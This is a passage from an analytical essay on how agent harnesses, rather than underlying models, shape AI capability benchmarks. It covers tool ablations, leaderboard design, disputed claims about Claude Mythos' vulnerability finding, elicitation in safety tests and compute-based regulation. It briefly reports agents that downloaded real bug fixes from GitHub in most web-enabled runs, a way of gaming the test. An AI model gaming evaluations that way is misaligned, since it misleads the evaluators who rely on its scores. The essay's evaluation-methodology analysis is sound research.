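Most of the harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, which gives them an advantage in the comparison. Once the regression allows for each benchmark's difficulty, the term for such a harness measures its lead over the general-purpose harness on that benchmark alone. In effect, specialised harnesses get a separate estimate for each benchmark, while each model gets one estimate for all of them. If a model is good at programming and poor at web research, a single estimate can't capture both, and the difference counts as unexplained. As Gundlach and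 colleagues acknowledge, the results also depend on using HAL's general-purpose harness as the baseline, and a weaker baseline would make every other harness look better.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found the opposite order. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model both in a common harness called Terminus-2 and in its own company's harness, such as Claude Code for Claude. After adjusting for the benchmark, the estimated effects of the models spanned a range of 0.451, which is 5.2 times the range of 0.087 for the harnesses. But a wider range for the models is to be expected, because they ran from GPT-5-nano, a very small model, to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses were mature products.

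The claim that harnesses matter more than models is most plausible when the models are close in strength. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits the claim to such models and to long tasks. Its example is SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. That gain comes from a single change of harness, though, so it doesn't show how much harnesses matter on average.

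The scores from Harness-Bench show how much the answer depends on the sample. Their variance has three parts: differences between the models' averages, differences between the harnesses' averages, and a remainder that mixes interaction with the noise of single runs. These are the shares for the full grid of average scores, and after leaving out some of the weakest systems:

| Systems included | Models | Harnesses | Interaction and noise |
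|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models and seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Without those two models and the Nanobot harness | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Qwen and Gemma are the two weakest models, and the other eight are close in strength. Leaving out Qwen and Gemma lowers the models' share of the variance to 31%, about the same as the harnesses' 28%. Also leaving out Nanobot, the weakest harness on average, cuts the harnesses' share to 5%. Models can therefore explain about as much variance as harnesses or about ten times as much, depending on which systems are in the sample, just as Lewontin argued that heritability depends on the population.

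The last column also shows that much of the variation comes from neither part alone. Repeated runs would reveal how much of it is noise. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, uses repeated runs and reports the variation between them separately from the interaction.

### Taking the tools away

Testers can also keep the harness and remove its tools. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 341 problems from advanced mathematics texts. The agent must write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its main tools are a scratchpad for testing pieces of Lean code, a search engine for Lean's mathematical library, and a build tool that compiles the whole solution and reports errors.

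On the 230 problems with a single proof to fill in, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with the loop and its tools, and 6 when it had to write the proof in one reply without tools. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 148 with the loop and tools and 3 without them. Developers often publish pairs of scores "with tools" and "without tools", but the difference can also reflect other changes. Here, the single reply also removed error messages, second attempts and nearly all of a budget of up to $200 per problem. In a matched-budget comparison, the core would write many independent proofs for the same money, and Lean would check whether any was correct.

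Exam questions can also be run with or without tools. Shi and colleagues gave agents tools for Humanity's Last Exam and several other question sets, and found that the tools sometimes made answers worse. Gemini models relied heavily on web search, and on some knowledge tests they replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one after reading conflicting pages. A low score with tools may therefore reflect how the core uses them, and the score without tools would help to show this.

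Arnal and colleagues then kept the loop and removed individual tools on a set of 72 problems. They ran the full system three times, which shows how much the score varies by chance:

| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All, three identical runs | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| No scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No build tool | 24 | 39 |
| No scratchpad or build tool | 1 | 4 |
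| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Identical runs differed by at most two problems, so the small changes after removing the scratchpad or the library search are not evidence that either tool helps. Sol solved one more problem without the scratchpad than in its best full run.

Removing the scratchpad and the build tool together made the score collapse, because both report errors from Lean and each can largely replace the other. For Sol, the interaction is about −37 problems, meaning that removing both tools lost about 37 more problems than the two separate losses combined. Removing only one tool at a time would have made the scratchpad look useless and the build tool modestly helpful, although access to Lean's error messages accounts for nearly all of the score. Removing the build tool also didn't fully remove its function, because Sol reconstructed its command through the scratchpad on 26 of the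 72 problems.

The agents could also read the relevant textbook passage, and nearly always did, but it made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 problems with the passage and 200 without it. The researchers suggest that current models have already learned this mathematics well enough.

Two features of the harness had much larger effects than the textbook for some models. When the history grew too long, the harness compressed it into a summary and let the agent continue. It also rejected most attempts to give up before the agent had spent 10% of its budget. From the logs, Arnal and colleagues worked out how many problems each model would have solved if its run had ended at the first compression, or at the first attempt to give up:

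| Model | Full harness | Ended at first compression | Ended at first attempt to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 281 | 269 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 79 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 96 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

With the full harness, DeepSeek and Gemini each solved about 30 more problems than Opus 4.8. With neither feature, Opus 4.8 would have beaten both. These figures were calculated after the runs, and an agent told that its history had a length limit might have worked more efficiently. Still, a rule about when to accept "I give up" was enough to reverse the order of the models.

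### Models trained in their own harness

Companies can train a model inside the harness they sell with it. The model learns that harness's tools and formats, and engineers adapt the harness to the model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may explain Claude Code's high scores on CORE-Bench, though their data can't confirm it. Only Claude models ran in Claude Code there, so we don't know whether other models would have gained as much.

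If a model and a harness have adapted to each other, replacing either one is not a fair test. Moving the model to another harness measures its performance with unfamiliar tools, as in a post-hoc ablation. Putting another model in the harness tests the harness with a model that never learned to use it. Either change can produce a large loss, even if the model and the harness are each no better than the alternatives. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points in another harness, while the original models varied far less.

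In current commercial systems, models seem to gain less from running in their own developer's harness. On the 45 hardest bugs, Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier bugs, Claude Code led by about 2 points. In AutoformBench, Claude Opus 5 solved 218 problems in Claude Code and 211 in the researchers' own loop. Claude Code alone solved 20 problems and the loop alone solved 13, a split that chance would produce fairly often. In 18 of the 20, both agents followed the same mathematical approach, but the researchers' loop stopped before finishing. In Harness-Bench, OpenAI's Codex ranked sixth of seven harnesses running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the general tasks, but first on a set of just 26 tasks with images and other media.

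Training in a harness may still have an effect that these results don't show. A company may train its models in many harnesses, which would make them good in all of them and leave no visible advantage in the company's own harness. METR also tested Codex with the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better.

A developer could measure the effect by training one copy of a core in harness A and another in harness B, with the same amount of compute, and testing both copies in both harnesses. If AB is the score of the copy trained in A and tested in B, the average benefit of a familiar harness is

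(AA + BB − AB − BA)/2

Testing the original core in both harnesses as well would show whether the training improved skills that carry over between harnesses. Outsiders can't retrain closed models, so they can't run this experiment on them.

### What a leaderboard should fix or vary

The order of models on a leaderboard can depend heavily on the harness. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models kept the same order in two different harnesses only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the order mostly stayed the same. Some of the changes on GAIA may be noise between models with similar scores, but designers still need to define a leaderboard's purpose before they can decide what to hold constant.

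| Purpose | Keep the same | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| Compare cores | Tasks, tools, budget and a set of several harnesses | The core |
| Compare harnesses | Tasks, budget and a set of several cores | The harness |
| Predict what a customer will get | The exact core, harness version and settings on sale | Tasks like the customer's |
| Find the most a core can do | The core and the tasks | Harness, tools and budget |
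| Track progress over time | Tasks and scoring | Old and new cores in old and new harnesses |

Comparing cores in one shared harness takes less work than using several, but it may favour a model that trained in that harness or happens to suit its format. Harness-Bench would have ranked Qwen3.8-27B far behind Gemma-4-31B if Goose had been the only harness, and ahead of it if OpenCode had been. Averaging over several harnesses reduces this problem, and publishing the separate scores lets readers see when a model works badly with a particular harness, which the average can hide.

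To find the most a core can do, the designers should choose its best harness on one set of tasks and report its score with that harness on another. Simply reporting the core's highest score in any harness can overstate its ability, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. When Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model and tested it on new tasks, agents fully completed 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points more of them than with a single harness for all models. Average scores, which include partial credit, hardly changed.

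Every kind of leaderboard needs the same rules on internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Leaderboard designers also need to inspect the harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues dropped one harness from HAL after discovering that its built-in examples included test questions.

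## When has the wrapper been mistaken for the model, and what follows?

When a core and its harness share one score, people can overrate or underrate the core. They overrate it when they credit it with work that the surrounding software did. HRM's developers, for example, credited its brain-inspired design with gains that came mostly from a refinement loop. People underrate the core when they credit the software with the core's work, or take a low score in one harness as the limit of the core's ability. Three public claims in 2026 raised these problems. Two of them involved a "core" other than a language model: a dish of living neurons in one and a simulated fly brain in the other.

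### Neurons that play Doom

In February 2026 the Australian company Cortical Labs posted a video of 200,000 human neurons on a chip playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. The neurons played badly, and Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, compared them to a beginner who has never seen a computer, according to Futurism's *Researchers Get Human Brain Cells Running Doom*. But Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported that the neurons and their learning algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone, which suggested that the cells were contributing to the learning.

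Much of this system runs on an ordinary computer. An encoder network turns the game's picture and the distances to nearby objects into electrical pulses, the cells fire in response, and a decoder turns counts of their spikes into moves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the software. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) highlights a warning from Sean Cole, the independent developer who built the system. Cole wrote that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it might learn to play by itself.

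Cole therefore added two ablation modes, which replace the spike counts with zeros or with random numbers. The project documentation on Mintlify quotes his reply to sceptics, which is that the system learns nothing in either mode. He adds that the decoder in the video was linear and had no bias term, so the choice of move depended only on the spikes:

scores for the moves = *W* × spike counts

This makes the test with zeros uninformative. If every count is zero, every move scores zero whatever the weights *W* are, so the decoder can't learn. Random counts would let it learn a fixed preference for some moves, but they contain no information about the game. Both tests show that the decoder needs that information, but not that the cells do more than pass it on. A passive component that turned stronger pulses into more spikes could pass both tests while the encoder did all the learning.

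A rerun without living cells supports this objection. In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz reports 451 episodes on one type of hardware, across 15 random seeds. The agent passed a modest reward threshold in 27% of episodes with the signal intact, 7% when random numbers replaced it and 8% when zeros did. Buntz concluded that the decoder wasn't playing alone and that only a test on a live dish could show whether neurons learn. But his result also means that a system with no neurons passed the test meant to show the neurons' contribution.

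The article also doesn't explain what supplied the spikes in the "intact" signal. Cole's documentation describes the simulator's spikes as random. If Buntz used that simulator, he compared one kind of noise with another, and the difference might come from the size of the numbers. The results also varied greatly between seeds.

Cole's better reply is that the cells change with experience, and that the reward still improved after he froze the encoder. That means the encoder wasn't the only part learning, but the decoder could still have been learning. Freezing both would leave only the cells able to learn.

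Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe did this on a much simpler task. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), cultures steered an agent towards food on a 6 × 6 grid. The only input was whether the food lay ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind. The encoder, decoder and feedback rules stayed fixed during each trial. With the best settings, the agent's moves increasingly matched the input over five episodes. They showed almost no such trend when the dish held only the culture medium, or when the researchers scrambled which region of the chip controlled which move.

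This is much better evidence that living cells adapted to a task. But Zhou and colleagues compared the top and bottom 1% of settings, and found a rising trend in the top group and a falling one in the bottom group. Picking the best and worst of many noisy results can produce both trends by chance, so the controls would need to be selected the same way. They do report that learning recurred when they tried the chosen settings on different cultures.

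The cultures also scored 1.18 and 1.25 times as much as a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning program, over the same number of steps. But the researchers deliberately left out simpler methods such as lookup tables, and three if-then rules would come close to solving this task. These results don't show how much the cells contributed to playing Doom, where the trained software has a much larger role.

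### A fly whose body could already walk

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to a body. The article contrasted this with earlier projects that used machine learning instead of brain data.

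Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a system that combines a brain model with ready-made body controllers. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons, connected according to a wiring map of a real fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input such as taste to the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One controls forward speed, two control steering, and others start grooming or feeding. The body controllers then turn these commands into joint movements. Other researchers had trained the walking controllers to imitate real flies.

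The controllers therefore did nearly all the work of coordinating the legs, while the brain model set when the fly moved, how fast and in which direction. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps. The critique *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the simulation includes none of these neurons. The simulated vision had little effect on behaviour, and Eon Systems calls it somewhat "decorative".

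Eon's account doesn't include a test that replaces the brain model. One control would keep the body but replace the brain model with a few rules, such as turning towards the side that tastes sugar. Another would shuffle the connections between the model's neurons while keeping their number and strength the same. If the fly still found its food, the real wiring wouldn't matter for this demonstration. The wiring may well matter, because earlier work had produced feeding and grooming responses from the brain model without a body. But Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each command should affect the body, which could hide a poor brain model.

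Eon Systems states most of these limits itself. It compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, and warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour. This account is much more modest than the phrase "full brain emulation" suggests.

### Who found the software flaws?

The dispute over AI-found software flaws involved both mistakes. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, credited the model and described a simple harness. They ran the model in Claude Code with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, pointed each copy at a different file, and had a final copy check the reports.

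Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argued that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving eight smaller or cheaper models the code containing two of the best-known flaws Mythos had found. All eight recognised the simpler flaw, and one fully explained the subtler one.

These models didn't have to search for anything. Fort had already isolated the relevant code, as he says a good system would, and he acknowledges that the test doesn't show small models finding and exploiting flaws unaided. His question about the subtler flaw also named the part of the code to think about, according to the critique *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

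Fort had also left out a control for false alarms. After a reader raised the point, he gave models the repaired version of the simpler code. The six models in his table had flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they correctly cleared the repaired version in only 6 of 18. A program that called everything vulnerable would have matched their perfect score on the flawed code. Fort replied that the surrounding system matters because it has to catch such errors. That is reasonable, but the false alarms make the small models' 8 out of 8 much less impressive.

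The security company Semgrep tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, under conditions closer to Anthropic's. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes asking the models to find the vulnerability in a file, with eight runs each. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the models ran in Claude Code with tools, and none found either flaw when given the whole file. Eight failures are weak evidence, though, because a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

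Another company reached nearly the opposite conclusion with two of the same models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes running GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, using a workflow that splits the code into chunks for review. Vidoc concluded that public models already have the capabilities Anthropic had described. The two companies may have counted success differently, but the contrast suggests that a failure in one harness is weak evidence of what these models can find in another.

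The evidence suggests that the ability to write exploits comes from the model rather than the wrapper. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same 50 known flaws in a browser component, with five attempts at each. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in 250 attempts and Mythos produced 181, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds that every attempt started from a known crash, the test omitted some of the browser's usual defences, and Anthropic ran it. A separate benchmark of 41 flaws also supports the model as the source. Anthropic reports that Mythos succeeded on 21 of them. The only other model to succeed on any did so on 2, and only with a proprietary harness.

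The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos was on a fixed budget. It thought earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

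Tests by the outside security firm XBOW, in which the core was swapped, give some evidence that the model helped here too. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. However, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports a big gap between raw models and custom harnesses on one class of flaw, though it scored Mythos by a different method from the other models.

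AISLE's position has since narrowed. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims to match Mythos at discovering unknown flaws with widely available models, but not at writing exploits or general reasoning. So "the system, not the model" may be roughly right for discovery, but it greatly understates the core's role in exploitation. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the model and AISLE sells the system.

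People are part of these systems too. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings. A fair test would run Mythos and an older model in both Anthropic's simple harness and AISLE's system, using code whose flaws nobody has published. Each combination would get the same budget and hours of expert help, and the results would include false alarms as well as real flaws found.

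### Elicitation in safety tests

Safety evaluators usually want to know the most a model could enable someone to do. A weak harness can make a dangerous model look safe, and anyone with access to the model can later build a better harness. Evaluators can't avoid this problem by testing in the harness the developer sells, because it may be poorly suited to the test.

METR found an example when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In METR's harness, the model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In OpenAI's harness, Codex, the estimate was under an hour. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the comparison is approximate. But an evaluator who had used Codex alone would probably have reported less than half the time horizon.

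A specialised harness can cause the opposite error. Gundlach and colleagues warn that harnesses built for one benchmark may overfit to it and generalise poorly. Picking the best result after the fact also inflates scores. When METR took the best result on each task from any agent it had tested, the combined "agent" had a time horizon of about 10 hours. METR uses this figure to check that its tasks can still measure longer horizons. It doesn't think anyone could build an agent that good with only one attempt per task.

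Current policies mostly ask for strong elicitation without specifying a standard harness. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) aims to estimate the full capability that a realistic attacker could extract. It calls for the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also allow for fine-tuning. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks signatories to match the elicitation skills of likely misusers and the tools and scaffolding of the expected use.

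These are sensible aims, but outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has met them. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared every elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR didn't verify this independently, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published evaluation.

A test with the "best available" harness also goes out of date. The weights of a released model stay the same while harnesses improve, so a test that was thorough in January may understate the risk by June. Evaluators can leave a safety margin, and they should repeat the test when a much better harness appears. Developers may need to protect harnesses as well as weights. Gundlach and colleagues note that the code behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, and that a good harness that works with many models could improve them all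 at once.

### Laws for models and laws for systems

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to regulate the core, the whole system or both. The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates both, and under it a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. California has separate laws for each. The table compares what triggers the main rules.

| Law | What it regulates | Trigger | Effect of a better harness |
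|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the European Commission | None on the compute count, but the Commission may consider the model's tools |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system | Intended use, such as screening job applicants | May count as a substantial modification |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | The model and its developer | More than 10²⁶ training operations | None |
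| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | The service offered to users | Human-like conversation that can meet social needs | Can bring a service within the law |

A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate training compute before training ends, and regulators don't have to agree on a benchmark or a harness. But it measures only one input to capability. In a statement of 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations.

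If Kaplan counts operations as California does, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Many may still exceed the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the EU's text also mentions the compute developers spend generating synthetic training data. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

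Harnesses can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations gains as much from its tools as it would from five times the training compute, it performs like a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶, but its legal position in California doesn't change. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a harness doesn't meet that threshold, however much it improves performance, because it uses no training compute.

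Rules for systems deal with this better because they apply to what people use. They can cover a small core with a powerful harness, and the EU requires providers of high-risk systems to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The weakness of these rules is that they depend on a known use. A general model that can help with thousands of tasks, some of them dangerous, may do harm through a system that nobody registered or described.

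So it is better to use both kinds of rule than to choose between them. Kaplan's statement is a good reason not to judge a model's power by training compute alone, but it is not a reason to stop tracking compute, which he also calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The EU can designate models below the threshold, which addresses part of the problem. California's law requires a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027.

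The US government has also acted against particular models without using a compute threshold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The government can use this approach to respond to a capability that a threshold misses, but developers can't tell in advance when it will apply to them.

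### The minimum that a capability claim should report

Regulators, evaluators and buyers could judge most of these claims more easily if each came with a few more facts. The example below uses an invented coding agent.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Parts | Core and harness with version numbers, a terminal, no internet access, no human help |
| Budget | Up to $4 and one submission per task |
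| Full system | 68 of 100 tasks |
| Bare core | 55, with the same core and budget in a plain loop |
| Swapped core | 41, with an older core in the full harness |
| Runs | Five of each version, with totals that varied by up to 4 tasks |

The newer core solves 13 more tasks in the harness than in the plain loop, and 27 more than the older core does in the same harness. A fourth set of runs, with the older core in the plain loop, would show whether the harness's gain depends on the core, and is worth including if resources allow.

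A closed model's developer can run all of these tests even if outsiders can't. The same tests work for systems without a language model, as long as the testers choose a sensible replacement for the core. For the Doom system, the replacement could be a dish of culture medium without cells, with the encoder and decoder retrained from scratch. For the fly, it could be a brain with shuffled wiring. The fly's core can't walk on its own, so its makers should report which commands the brain produced and what the body controllers did with them.
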